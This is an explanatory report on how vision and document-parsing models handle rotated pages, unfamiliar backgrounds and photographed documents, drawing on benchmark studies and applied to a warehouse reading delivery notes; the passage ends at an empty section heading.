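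Goswami and colleagues trained the English version on about 11,000 documents, such as invoices and rent agreements, with equal numbers at each angle. It takes half a second per page on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. It picked the correct angle out of four on 96.81% of the English pages, compared with 65.49% for the best general vision-language model. On the Indian scripts, the English version's accuracy fell to 77.4%, and accuracy reached 92.68% only with training on those scripts. Wide margins and off-centre text caused many of the remaining errors.

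### When a corrector helps

The benchmark overstates how much any automatic rotation corrector would help at most sites, because three-quarters of its pages need correcting and the share at most sites is far smaller. The corrector can also do harm by rotating pages that were already upright.

Suppose a share r of pages arrives rotated, the corrector picks the right angle with probability a on every page, and a page that ends up the wrong way round is lost. Without the corrector, the lost share is r. With it, the lost share is

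r(1 − a) + (1 − r)(1 − a) = 1 − a.

The corrector therefore helps only when r exceeds 1 − a. At 96.81% accuracy, the threshold is 3.19%.

The threshold is the same for a reader that copes with some rotated pages. If its accuracy is U on upright pages and T on rotated ones, the corrector changes overall accuracy by

(r − (1 − a)) × (U − T).

For docTR on the receipts, this predicts a gain of 48.0 points, and the measured gain was 47.5. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, U and T differ by less than a point, so a corrector could add almost nothing to its score on receipts, no matter how many were rotated.

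At a site where 0.5% of pages are rotated, a corrector with 96.81% accuracy would raise the number of lost pages from 5 per thousand to about 32. Accuracy also varies by type of page. The 96.81% combines 2 errors on 347 receipts with 25 on 500 computer-generated pages, so the corrector would help only if more than about 0.6% of receipts or 5% of computer-generated pages were rotated. Even at the receipt error rate, it would do slightly more harm than good at this site.

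### The historical-books project

Mendez, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional Books — Visual Elements*, extracted millions of illustrations and other visual elements from nearly a million scanned books at Harvard. In the sample they checked by hand, 93.0% of the elements were upright, 5.6% were rotated 90° clockwise, 1.3% were rotated 90° counter-clockwise and 0.03% were upside down.

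About 7% of the images were rotated, so a corrector that was right 96.81% of the time would have more than halved the number of wrongly oriented images. But that accuracy was measured on receipts and computer-generated pages. Mendez and colleagues tried several pretrained orientation models, though not the one from *Seeing Straight*, and found none accurate enough. They suspect that historical pages differ too much from the models' training data, and that tightly cropped pictures lack the cues the models use.

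They then trained their own classifier on 7,904 hand-corrected images, each shown at all four angles. It was right on 91.34% of test images, so following all its suggestions would help only if more than 8.66% of images needed correcting. Only 7% did, and automatic rotation would have left 8% or 9% the wrong way round.

Mendez and colleagues recognised that wrongly rotating upright images was the costlier error, so they rotated an image only when the classifier's confidence was at least 0.99. Such a rule breaks the assumption that the corrector is equally accurate on every page. If it puts right a share c of the rotated images and spoils a share f of the upright ones, it helps when

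r × c > (1 − r) × f.

With 7% rotated and c at 80%, f can be as high as 6%. Using the rule, they rotated 1,612,624 of 16.7 million images, or 9.7%. That is more than the 7% in the sample, so either the classifier still wrongly rotated many upright images or rotated images were more common in this set than in the sample.

A bias towards answering "upright" lowers models' scores on RotBench but is an advantage under this formula. GPT-5 got all 50 upright photographs right and about 60% of the rotated ones. If it never wrongly rotated an upright picture, it would help at any site, however few pictures were rotated. But a perfect score on 50 pictures is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%. Voting can remove the bias. It cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on upright pictures from 95% to 54%.

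### Applying this to the warehouse

If 0.5% of the warehouse's delivery notes are rotated and a cautious corrector fixes 80% of them, it helps overall only if it spoils fewer than 4 in every 1,000 upright notes. To be reasonably sure of that, the warehouse would have to run it on about 750 upright notes without an error. A test set divided equally among four angles is inefficient for this check because only a quarter of its pages are upright.

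Reading a photograph's orientation tag is simpler than running a rotation corrector and may make one unnecessary. Phones often store a photograph as the sensor recorded it and save its orientation in a tag in the file, so a program that ignores the tag will pass a sideways picture to the parser. Reading the tag fixes those cases without guessing the orientation, but it doesn't correct perspective skew in pages photographed at an angle.

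The parser may also already correct rotation. *A Hybrid Architecture for Multi-Stage Claim Document Understanding* (2026) describes an insurance-claims system that relies on the rotation correction built into the OCR program PaddleOCR v3, which handled rotated pages in the developers' tests. The warehouse can check its own parser by running a few hundred notes upright and at each of the other three angles. If accuracy stays the same, a separate corrector won't improve it.

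## How an unfamiliar background changes what a model sees

A new background can change a model's answer even when the object itself is unchanged, because the model may have learned to use the surroundings to identify the object. Dim light and rotation, by contrast, alter the whole picture.

### Why training rewards use of the background

Training lowers a network's loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The usual loss for one picture is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right label. Suppose 95% of the ships in the training pictures are at sea and 95% of the trucks are on land. One ship is small and blurred, and its shape favours "ship" over "truck" by odds of only 4 to 1. A network that uses only the shape gives p = 0.80, for a loss of 0.22.

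Sea is 19 times as common behind ships as behind trucks, so a network that also uses the background can raise the odds that an image shows a ship from 4:1 to 76:1, which cuts the loss from 0.22 to 0.013. For a similar ship in a dry dock, the same network gives odds of 4:19, a probability of 0.17 and a loss of 1.75. Only 5% of ships are on land, so the average loss over ships like these still falls from 0.22 to 0.10. Training therefore favours the network that uses the background, even though it misclassifies the ship in the dry dock as a truck.

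The labels don't prevent a model from relying on the background, because the label "ship" applies to the whole picture and doesn't mark which pixels show the ship. Roder and Schweighofer (2026) add in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* that backgrounds often fill most of a picture and have simple features, which can make them easier to learn than the object. Researchers call this link between background and label a spurious correlation, because the background predicts the label in the training data but doesn't determine what the object is.

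Relying on the background helps a model recognize objects in familiar pictures. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and put them on plain or noisy backgrounds, and accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points. When they removed the object and kept only the scenery, six representative models still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A supplier that tests only on pictures like its training pictures will measure the benefit of relying on the background but miss the errors it causes when the background is unfamiliar.

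Researchers still measure this problem with two test sets from 2020, ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds. ImageNet-9 contains objects from nine broad categories placed on backgrounds from other photographs. Waterbirds contains birds pasted onto land or water. In its training pictures, about 95% of landbirds and 95% of waterbirds have their usual background, so only 56 of 1,113 waterbirds are on land. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned pictures, recognised 88.3% of the waterbirds on water and 70.1% of those on land.

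### The hardest backgrounds for 40 classifiers

The result of a test with unfamiliar backgrounds depends on how the backgrounds are chosen. Random backgrounds may be too easy, and backgrounds chosen because a particular model fails on them may be hard only for that model. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested whether backgrounds that are hard for some classifiers are also hard for others.

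Li cut eight kinds of object out of photographs and pasted them at a fixed size onto eight kinds of background, with 100 examples of each object and each background. This made 6,400 pictures across 64 combinations. The 40 classifiers scored from 63.1% to 88.9% on ImageNet. Li split them into two halves by pairing classifiers of similar accuracy and flipping a coin to assign one of each pair to each half.

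There are 40,320 ways to give each of the eight kinds of object its own kind of background. Li picked the pairing on which the first half of the classifiers was least accurate, then tested the second half on that pairing and on 200 random pairings of the same objects and backgrounds. Each classifier had to choose among the eight objects, so guessing would score 12.5%.

On 1,600 new photographs, the second half's accuracy averaged 50.3% over the random pairings and 43.7% on the hardest one. The loss of 6.6 points has a lower bound of 4.2, and a third set of photographs gave a loss of 7.1. These averages hide large differences between objects:

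| Object | Background in the hardest pairing | Points lost compared with random backgrounds | Photographs of the object that also contain that background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Building | 22.9 | 37% |
| Truck | Sea | 13.9 | 2% |
| Bus | Concrete wall | 6.9 | 19% |
| Cat | Grass | 6.4 | 5% |
| Horse | Snow | 2.6 | 3% |
| Dog | Sky | 1.3 | 18% |
| Train | Tree | 0.2 | 60% |
| Car | Clouds | −1.8 (a gain) | 16% |

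Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea account for most of the loss in accuracy. When Li removed those two objects and two backgrounds, the hardest remaining pairing lowered accuracy by about 3 points, with a lower bound under 1. On the first photographs, accuracy in the half used to choose the pairing was 51.3 points lower for aeroplanes in front of buildings than for the same aeroplanes on plain grey, but only 4.2 points lower for aeroplanes in front of clouds.

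Rarity alone doesn't explain which combinations are hard. Buildings, for example, are fairly common in photographs of aeroplanes in COCO, the source of both the pictures and the table's last column. The scoring may also have affected the results. Li added up each classifier's probabilities over all the ImageNet classes that belong to an object. "Dog" covers 118 classes and "aeroplane" only one, which probably favours "dog" when a classifier is unsure.

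Classifiers with high ImageNet accuracy generally lost less accuracy. In 79 pairs of classifiers, one was reliably ahead of the other over all 64 combinations, and none of these pairs reliably reversed on the hardest combination. A buyer comparing these classifiers would mostly have chosen the same one with either test, but only the harder test shows how much accuracy a classifier can lose on a bad background.

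### Why the first photographs did not count

Accuracy fell more on the photographs Li had used to choose the pairing. On those photographs, the accuracy of classifiers Li had not used to choose it fell 7.4 points, from 49.8% to 42.4%. Li still did not count this as evidence that the pairing is hard in general.

The reason is that the search covered 40,320 pairings. Some will look harder than they are because they happened to get awkward photographs, and a search for the worst result tends to find them. The second half's classifiers were new, but they were given the same awkward photographs. If the pairing had been fixed in advance, the lower bound on the loss would have been 5.2 points. Adjusting for the search reduced it to 1.3, below the 3 points that Li had set beforehand as the smallest loss worth counting. The results on the new photographs didn't need this adjustment because those photographs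 weren't used in the search.

A worst case found on one set of photographs can overstate the loss on another. In a second search, Li matched individual objects with individual backgrounds, again to make the first half of the classifiers fail as often as possible. The held-out classifiers lost 11.8 points on the original photographs, but only 2.8 when Li applied the same matches by position to new photographs. With the pairing of whole categories, they lost 6.6 points on both sets.

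A deployer can make the same mistake. If the warehouse searches its records for the pictures that its image service labels worst, the error rate on those pictures will overstate how often the service fails. The warehouse should use them to form a suspicion, such as "parcels on the blue conveyor belt are a problem", and then test it by photographing other parcels on that belt.

### The paste-back control

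Pasting can itself confuse a classifier, for example by leaving a hard edge around the object. Li checked for this by cropping and resizing each object's own surroundings in the same way as the other backgrounds, then pasting the object back onto them. Any change in the answers must come from the editing. Li excluded any classifier whose number of correct answers out of 800 changed by more than eight.

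Six of the 20 held-out classifiers failed this check on the new photographs, so the main result covers the other 14. Pasting had made four of the six *more* accurate. Including all six would have raised the loss slightly, to 6.9 points.

The check bounds only the net change, so a classifier can pass even if pasting spoils ten answers and corrects ten others. It also can't reveal an effect that appears only when the object and its new background differ in lighting or sharpness. The comparison with random pairings gives some protection, because those pictures contain the same cut-out objects and backgrounds. Li also blurred the objects' edges and, separately, trimmed them by a pixel, and the loss stayed above 6 points both times.

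### A larger drop with generated backgrounds

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) report a much larger effect in *Concept Regions Matter*. They built a benchmark of 33,000 pictures, COVAR, from 50 ImageNet photographs in each of 33 classes. An image-editing model, Emu2, put each object into 20 settings, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track. They then tested CLIP, which classifies a picture by choosing the label whose text matches it most closely.

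One version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, was on average 23.78 points less accurate on the edited pictures than on the originals. Its accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (birds that live along streams). Other versions of CLIP tended to lose accuracy on the same classes, though not always. The average over 33 classes is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy a deployer would lose on its own objects.

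Some of the drop may come from the editing. Agarwal and colleagues prompted Emu2 to leave the object intact, but a generative model can alter the object's details while redrawing the scene. They report no control in which Emu2 redrew a picture without changing the kind of background.

Other studies give a rough idea of what editing costs:

- In Li's paste-back check, net accuracy changed by at most about 2 points for any of the 40 classifiers.
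- *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports losses of about 6 to 7 points for three recent encoders on ImageNet-9 when the new background came from the *same* class as the object. Some of that loss must come from ordinary differences between backgrounds.
- Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, made placebo edits, repainting patches of background that contained no labelled object. These moved two vision-language models' answers about a tenth as far as erasing the object in question did. That would still be enough to move a 50% probability to about 60%.

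These kinds of editing would probably explain a few of COVAR's 23.78 points, but none of the three studies used Emu2. Some classes lost nothing, so Emu2 doesn't spoil every object. It could still have damaged images of lizards and slugs more than images of warplanes, because recognising a particular lizard depends on fine detail. The 23.78 points are best read as the combined effect of new backgrounds and Emu2's editing.

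### A dispute over the cause

Unedited photographs avoid this problem. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built the CounterAnimal dataset from photographs of 45 kinds of animal, some in common surroundings and some in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. CLIP models were notably less accurate on the unusual group, and the researchers attributed this to reliance on the background.

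Agarwal and colleagues dispute that explanation. The photographs in the two groups show different individual animals, which also differ in pose, size and viewpoint. In their test, CLIP got 32.1% of the common ("easy") group wrong and 46.6% of the unusual ("hard") group. They attribute only 6.23% of the errors in the easy group and 7.26% of those in the hard group to the background. By that count, the background caused errors on 2.0% of easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones, which would explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap. Across the whole set, they attribute 60.4% of errors to confusion between similar classes, such as mistaking a jaguar for a cheetah.

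These figures come from a masking method that works as follows:

1. The method groups patches of the picture that CLIP's encoder represents with similar numbers, so that one group might cover the animal and another the grass.
2. It hides one group at a time by stopping every layer of the network from drawing on those patches. The pixels stay the same.
3. It measures how much the picture's similarity to the chosen label falls. If the similarity is s with everything visible and s_k with group k hidden, the group's importance is s − s_k, divided by the total for all groups.
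4. It compares the resulting map of importance with an outline of the object drawn by another program. Depending on which the map overlaps more, the error counts as object-driven or background-driven.
5. For object-driven errors, GPT-4o judges from the names of the two classes whether they look alike.

The method seems to find the parts of the picture that matter to CLIP. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the pixels it ranked highest with noise, CLIP's accuracy fell faster than it did with any other method they tried.

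But the most important part of a picture may not have caused the error. Suppose that hiding the jaguar in a picture lowers the picture's similarity to both "jaguar" and "cheetah" by 0.20, while hiding the grassland lowers its similarity to "cheetah" by 0.03 and to "jaguar" by 0.01. If the two labels would tie without the grassland, the grassland alone makes CLIP predict "cheetah". Yet the method would give the animal 87% of the importance (0.20 out of 0.23), count the error as object-driven and record it as a confusion between similar classes.

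The outlines also include other prominent objects. If CLIP names a bucket beside the animal, the error counts as object-driven, although a deployer would probably blame the surroundings. For both reasons, 6% and 7% are probably underestimates.

On COVAR's pictures with new backgrounds, a masking method attributes 15.6% of CLIP's errors to the background. Those errors occur on about 7.5% of the pictures, which is less than a third of the 23.78-point drop, even though Agarwal and colleagues intended to change only the backgrounds. Either Emu2's editing caused much of the drop, or backgrounds cause many errors that the masking method attributes to the object.

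Bersch and colleagues provide evidence that the background can change a model's answer when the model is nearly undecided. They pasted objects onto 1,137 backgrounds and ranked the combinations by how similar each pasted object was to the one originally there, using a measure derived from ten trained classifiers. Across 35 models, accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower for the least similar combinations than for the most similar. Pasting alone can't explain this trend, because all the pictures were composites. The trend also remained after adjustments for the object's size and position and for visible edges. Some backgrounds, mostly human-made surroundings, were exceptions and helped more as they became less related to the object.

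Bersch and colleagues also looked inside one vision transformer. In some of its errors, many image patches indicated the correct object, and the correct label was typically the model's second choice. But in most of the extra errors on unrelated backgrounds, few patches indicated the correct object.

Agarwal and colleagues are right that the gap on CounterAnimal doesn't measure reliance on the background, because too much else differs between the two groups. But their masking results don't show that the background matters little. The more useful experiment for a deployer is to keep the object the same and change the background. This test also works with a hosted service, whereas masking needs access to the model's internal values.

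### Small objects are more vulnerable

Agarwal and colleagues also made versions of the COVAR pictures with smaller objects and more background. The accuracy of the same version of CLIP fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of errors that the masking method attributed to the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. Cropping the original pictures more tightly raised accuracy slightly, to 54.8%. If the warehouse's camera hangs high above the belt, cropping each picture to the parcel may be the cheapest improvement.

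### Training on swapped backgrounds

Roder and Schweighofer's remedy, Automated Background Swapping, breaks the link between object and background in the training pictures. A person first marks which squares of a coarse grid contain the object in a few hundred pictures (287 for Waterbirds, which took a little over four hours). A small network learns from these to separate object from background in the rest of the training set. A second program fills the holes where the objects were, and the classifier then trains on objects pasted onto randomly chosen backgrounds. The sea now appears behind both classes equally often, so the classifier can no longer lower its loss by using it.

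The table gives accuracy on the worst combination of object and background. Spawrious contains generated pictures of four dog breeds, and Spurious Vehicles contains generated pictures of four types of car and truck.

| Test | Ordinary training | Best earlier method | Background swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, with a few unusual combinations in training | 74.9% | 90.7% | 93.0% |
| Waterbirds, with none | 33.4% | 79.1% | 92.2% |
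| Spawrious, hardest version | 51.3% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Spurious Vehicles | 9.5% | 87.5% | 87.2% |

The second row matters most to a deployer whose pictures all come from one site. Many earlier methods need at least some training pictures that break the pattern, and did no better than ordinary training without them. The method that ranked first in the last two rows also swaps or removes backgrounds, but it needs an exact outline of the object in every training picture. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, also report more than 90% on Waterbirds without any unusual combinations in training, using synthetic pictures.

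Results on Waterbirds somewhat overstate how well background swapping works, because the test pictures are cut-and-paste composites like the ones the method trains on. Roder and Schweighofer also warn that the method does not remove misleading features of the object itself. If every damaged parcel in the training pictures has a red inspection sticker, the sticker will move to the new background along with the parcel.

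The deployer also needs its own labelled pictures and a model it can train further, which rules out the warehouse's image service unless the supplier sells such training.

Some vision-language models can be corrected more simply, with an instruction in the prompt. When Roder and Schweighofer told Qwen3-VL to ignore the background, it scored 70.6% on its worst combination of bird type and background in Waterbirds, without any training. It scored much lower without that instruction. CLIP, given only the class names, scored 31.5%.

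The warehouse can also change the real background by putting a plain board behind the parcels. This may help, because in Li's tests no background was reliably more than a point better than plain grey, and many were far worse. However, the board also removes any familiar scenery that was helping the model. The warehouse can check whether the board helps overall by photographing the same parcels with and without it.

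## How document readers fail on photographed pages

A phone photograph of a delivery note can combine poor light, a tilt and a cluttered background. Parsing a document can also go wrong in more ways than classifying it, because a parser has to return every word and number in the right order and put each number in the right row and column. Even if every character is legible, the parser can list a quantity beside the wrong item.

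### Finding regions, then reading them

Many parsers work in stages:

1. A layout detector finds the regions of the page, such as paragraphs, tables and formulas, and decides the order in which to read them.
2. The program cuts each region out of the picture.
3. A reader, nowadays usually a small vision-language model, turns each cut-out into text, a table or a formula.
4. The program joins the results in reading order.

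This works well on flat pages because the reader processes each region in fine detail. But it can't recover anything that the detector missed or cut off.

Layout detectors have usually drawn upright rectangles. On a page tilted by 5°, a table row 2,000 pixels wide is about 175 pixels higher at one end than the other (2,000 × tan 5°). If the rows are 50 pixels apart, any upright rectangle that holds the whole row also holds parts of its neighbours, and the article number at the left end is level with a quantity three or four rows away. On a curved page the tilt changes from point to point, so no single rotation straightens it.

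Cai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *TeleOCR*, checked how much this matters by flattening photographed pages with separate software before parsing them. Flattening alone substantially improved the multi-stage parsers. Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DocPTBench*, ran a similar test. They simulated a photograph of each of 981 digital pages, added 400 real photographs of 100 of those pages, and ran all the pictures through a commercial flattening program. The table shows edit distance on English pages, averaged over text, formulas, tables and reading order (lower is better).

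| | Design | Digital original | Photographed | Photographed, then flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL | Multi-stage | 10.5% | 37.5% | 15.9% |
| dots.ocr | End-to-end | 12.5% | 33.7% | 16.3% |

Flattening removed about 80% of the added error for both parsers, and 60% to 70% on Chinese pages. The flattening program may also have cropped or sharpened the pictures, so correcting the page's shape may not account for all of the gain. Photographs raised edit distance by an average of 25 percentage points for the specialised parsers tested and 18 for the general vision-language models.

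### Writing out the page directly

An end-to-end model such as dots.ocr takes the whole page and writes out the result piece by piece. General vision-language models can parse documents in the same way. If x is the picture and y₁, y₂, … are the pieces of text, the probability of the whole output is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

This design uses no cut-outs, so a badly drawn rectangle can't spoil the result. But the model produces each new piece of text from both the picture and the text it has already written. Where blur or glare hides the print, the earlier text may largely determine what comes next. The model may then continue with something plausible, repeat a passage or stop early. Cai and colleagues list repetition and invented text among the common weaknesses of this design. Multi-stage parsers can have the same problem inside a single cut-out, because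 their readers usually write text the same way.

Other features of photographs cause trouble for both designs:

- **Glare** erases print, and its edge can look like the border of a region. Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real5-OmniDocBench*, report that older multi-stage tools often make this mistake.
- **Screen patterns**, known as moiré, appear when the grid of pixels on a screen overlaps with the grid on the camera's sensor. If 100 columns of screen pixels fall on 101 columns of the sensor, a light and dark band repeats every 101 columns. Such bands can resemble the ruled lines of a table.
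- **Clutter** may include other papers on the desk. A layout detector can mark their text as part of the page, and an end-to-end model can copy it out.

### How the scores work

Most of these benchmarks combine three scores. The text score is based on d, the edit distance also used in the tests on rotated pages. This distance is the number of character edits needed to correct the parser's text, divided by the length of the parser's text or the correct text, whichever is longer, so a perfect transcription has d = 0.

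Table similarity (TEDS) treats a table as a tree, with the table at the top, its rows below it and the cells below the rows. It is

TEDS = 100 × (1 − E / max(|T|, |T′|)),

where E is the smallest total cost of the edits that turn the parser's tree T into the correct tree T′, and |T| and |T′| are the numbers of nodes in each.

Formula matching (CDM) compares pictures. Different pieces of typesetting code can produce the same formula, so the scoring program renders both versions and matches their characters. The overall score is the mean of the three:

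Overall = (100 × (1 − d) + TEDS + CDM) / 3.

Baidu's parser PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 had an overall score of about 94.7 on scanned pages, based on a text edit distance of 0.036, a table similarity of 94.12 and a formula score of 93.65. The overall score leaves out reading order, which has its own edit distance, so a parser can score well overall and still return paragraphs in the wrong order.

### The same pages under five conditions

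OmniDocBench is the standard test for document parsers. The version that Cui and colleagues used has 1,355 pages in Chinese and English. They reproduced every page under five conditions, which gave 6,775 pictures with the same correct answers as the originals:

- scanned on an office machine, sometimes stapled or slightly askew
- warped by folding, rolling, crumpling or binding
- photographed from a screen
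- photographed in poor or uneven light
- photographed at an angle (skew)

Because the content stays the same, differences in a parser's score come from the way the page was captured.

| Overall score | Scanned | Warped | Screen | Lighting | Skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PP-StructureV3 | 84.68 | 59.34 | 66.89 | 73.38 | 37.98 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 89.59 | 66.53 | 71.65 | 76.02 | 61.28 |
| GLM-OCR | 92.67 | 90.68 | 91.75 | 91.12 | 85.39 |
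| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.47 | 88.90 | 88.86 | 89.53 | 89.45 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.74 | 92.48 | 92.78 | 93.28 | 92.66 |

Skew did the most damage to the weaker parsers. PP-StructureV3, an older multi-stage system, lost more than half its score. Its table similarity fell from 79.06 to 25.27, and its text distance rose from 0.094 to 0.557. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 also works in stages but lost only about two points, while the end-to-end DeepSeek-OCR 2 lost 28. Whether a parser is multi-stage or end-to-end therefore doesn't determine how well it handles skew.

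Better region outlines may partly explain PaddleOCR's improvement on photographed pages. *MDPBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared two earlier versions on 850 digital pages in 17 languages and three photographs of each page. The original PaddleOCR-VL scored 87.6 on the digital pages and 63.6 on the photographs. Version 1.5, which can draw region outlines of any shape, scored 87.4 and 75.2. Li and colleagues attribute the 11.6-point gain on photographs to the outlines, although other changes between the versions could have contributed.

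Cui and colleagues' results apply only to upright, legible pages. During quality control, they rotated sideways and upside-down pictures and retook any that were illegible. Their scores therefore don't measure how well PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 would read a delivery note photographed upside down.

MDPBench includes photographs taken from inverted angles, but mixes them with tilted, creased and badly lit ones. Average performance was 17.8% lower on photographs than on digital pages. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell only from 90.4 to 85.1, while DeepSeek-OCR's fell from 80.7 to 42.2. Average performance was also 14.0% lower in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet than in those that do.

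### Simulated damage and real photographs

Taking thousands of photographs is slow, so a deployer might prefer to simulate blur, shadows and creases with software. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tests both approaches on the same pages. Its benchmark, PureDocBench, has 1,475 pages of 66 kinds, including invoices, medical records and logistics documents. Language models wrote the source code for each page, a browser rendered it as an image, and the correct answers came from the same code.

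Each page has three versions. One is clean. Another has simulated damage from one of ten recipes, such as a fax, a worn photocopy or uneven lighting. The third is a real recapture: a phone photograph of a print, a photocopy or a screen, or a screenshot compressed by social media. On average, the 58 models lost 3.34 points under simulated damage and 11.61 under real recapture. The averages by design, calculated from the published scores, are:

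| | Models | Clean score | Loss, simulated | Loss, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-stage specialists | 13 | 67.3 | 5.2 | 14.2 |
| End-to-end specialists | 19 | 68.9 | 4.1 | 13.0 |
| General vision-language models | 26 | 69.6 | 1.8 | 9.3 |

General models lost the least, but they also differ from the specialists in size and training data, so the table can't show that their design is the reason.

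Two people examined the pages most likely to have lost detail and found 83 real photographs, or 5.6% of the total, whose text they could not verify. Most showed very long pages squeezed into a single frame. Excluding all 83 raised the real-photograph scores of 51 models by an average of 2.32 points, which is about a fifth of the loss on real photographs. The remaining loss is still nearly three times the loss on simulated ones.

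The size of that difference depends partly on the settings. The simulated damage was moderate, and harsher settings would have produced larger losses, but they would not necessarily have ranked the models correctly. Claude Opus 5 lost more under simulated damage (10.1 points) than under real recapture (7.7), while TeleOCR, the parser that Cai and colleagues built, lost less (7.8 versus 18.1), so no single correction factor would convert the simulated losses into the real ones.

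The rankings also changed a lot. TeleOCR came first on clean pages but eighth on real recaptures. Gemini 3.1 Pro moved from 32nd to fifth, and its score rose slightly, from 70.04 to 71.98. A deployer who chose a parser by its score on clean pages could easily pick the wrong one for photographs.

### Why one parser scores 93 on one test and 59 on another

PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 had the highest average in Cui and colleagues' comparison, at 93.19, but it averaged 59.33 over the three versions of PureDocBench. Cui and colleagues are on the Baidu team that develops PaddleOCR, so a buyer might suspect they built a test to suit their own product.

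The camera accounts for only a small part of the gap. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 scored 64.46 on PureDocBench's *clean* pages, almost 29 points below its average on Cui and colleagues' scans and photographs. Its score fell another 10.2 points on real recaptures of the pages.

Nor is there much sign that Baidu's photographs favoured its parser. Wild-OmniDocBench, built by other researchers, is another set of recaptured OmniDocBench pages. PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 does well there too:

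| Wild-OmniDocBench | Overall score |
|---|---|
| TeleOCR | 88.53 |
| Xiaomi-OCR-0 | 87.94 |
| OvisOCR2 | 87.91 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 87.36 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 87.33 |
| HunyuanOCR-1.5 | 77.62 |

Cai and colleagues reported TeleOCR's score in August 2026, and *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report* (2026) followed in September. The Xiaomi report gives its model 95.24 on Baidu's benchmark, so PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 no longer leads there. Xiaomi's higher score is weaker evidence that the benchmark is fair than it appears, because Xiaomi's system uses a Baidu layout detector and was trained on data that PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 and seven other models helped label. Still, Cui and colleagues also published very poor results for PP-StructureV3, their own team's system.

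If the photographs are not the main cause, the explanation must lie in the pages, the scoring or the training. Other parsers also score much lower on PureDocBench's clean pages than on Cui and colleagues' scans, which suggests that its pages are harder, its scoring is stricter, or both:

| | Scanned OmniDocBench pages | Clean PureDocBench pages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.74 | 64.46 | 30.3 |
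| GLM-OCR | 92.67 | 68.65 | 24.0 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 92.11 | 75.87 | 16.2 |

PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 has the largest difference, and its separate scores may help explain why. On PureDocBench's clean pages, its table similarity was a respectable 82.70, but its formula score was 53.91 and its text distance was 0.432. Misread letters are unlikely to account for such a large text distance, since the pages are sharp and computer-generated, and the previous version read cropped blocks of English text in MDPBench with a distance of only 0.019.

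More probably, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 leaves out whole blocks, or divides the page in a way that the scoring program fails to match to the correct answers. Both benchmarks use the same three measures, but the scoring program has to pair each piece of output with part of the answer before applying them. Cai and colleagues found that most of TeleOCR's formula errors on a newer version of OmniDocBench came from differences in how finely the parser and the answer key divided the page. A deployer would care a great deal about omitted blocks but might not care at all about scoring mismatches. Someone would have to read the outputs to tell which had occurred, because average scores don't separate the two.

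The effect of training is harder to assess. OmniDocBench has been public since late 2024, and developers may have trained on its pages or chosen their methods to do well on similar ones. Cui and colleagues credit PaddleOCR-VL-1.6's robustness partly to training on varied lighting, which is a legitimate way to prepare a model for photographs and requires no test pages. PureDocBench uses newly generated pages to reduce the chance that models have seen them, but models could also score low on these pages because they are harder.

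One comparison suggests that development has concentrated on OmniDocBench. In an earlier round of PureDocBench, version 1.5 scored 73.01 on the clean pages, 8.5 points more than its successor, but the successor scored 1.1 points higher on Cui and colleagues' benchmark. Nearly all of the decline on PureDocBench is in text and formulas, while table similarity barely changed. Different test settings might also explain the decline, and one pair of versions is weak evidence.

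A better test would score models in the same way on new pages of the same kinds as OmniDocBench's. A large drop would point to training exposure. Researchers could also check whether models reproduce mistakes in OmniDocBench's answers, since a model working only from the page would be unlikely to make the same ones. An audit in *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* confirmed errors in 2,580 of 21,353 scored blocks, or 12.08%. Those errors also make differences of one or two points near the top of the rankings hard to trust.

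### What the errors look like

*How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* includes examples of individual errors:

| Version of the page | Correct content | Parser's output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean bill of lading | USD 426,370.00 | USD 420,370.00 |
| Clean software log | A timeout of 30,000 ms | A timeout of 300,000 ms |
| Simulated uneven lighting | Revenue growth of +11% | 112% |
| Simulated warping | 40% of a payment due on hardware delivery | 20%, the share due on project acceptance |
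| Photograph of a creased menu | Jerusalem Artichoke / Hazelnut / Truffle | Hazelnut is missing |
| Real recapture of an address | One address, with postcode 65926 | The address twice, with postcode 65262 |
| Compressed screenshot | A price range of $99–499 | $39–$99 |

These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each kind of error is. The first two errors occurred on clean pages, so a good photograph doesn't guarantee a correct reading. In the other five cases, the same parser had read the relevant detail correctly on the clean page.

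Several of the wrong values look ordinary. A stock clerk would probably notice a string of random symbols but has no reason to question a valid-looking postcode. On the bill of lading, GLM-OCR copied the amount in words correctly, so a program that compared the words with the figures could have caught the error. A quantity on a delivery note usually appears only once, so a program would have nothing to compare it with.

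### Invented text

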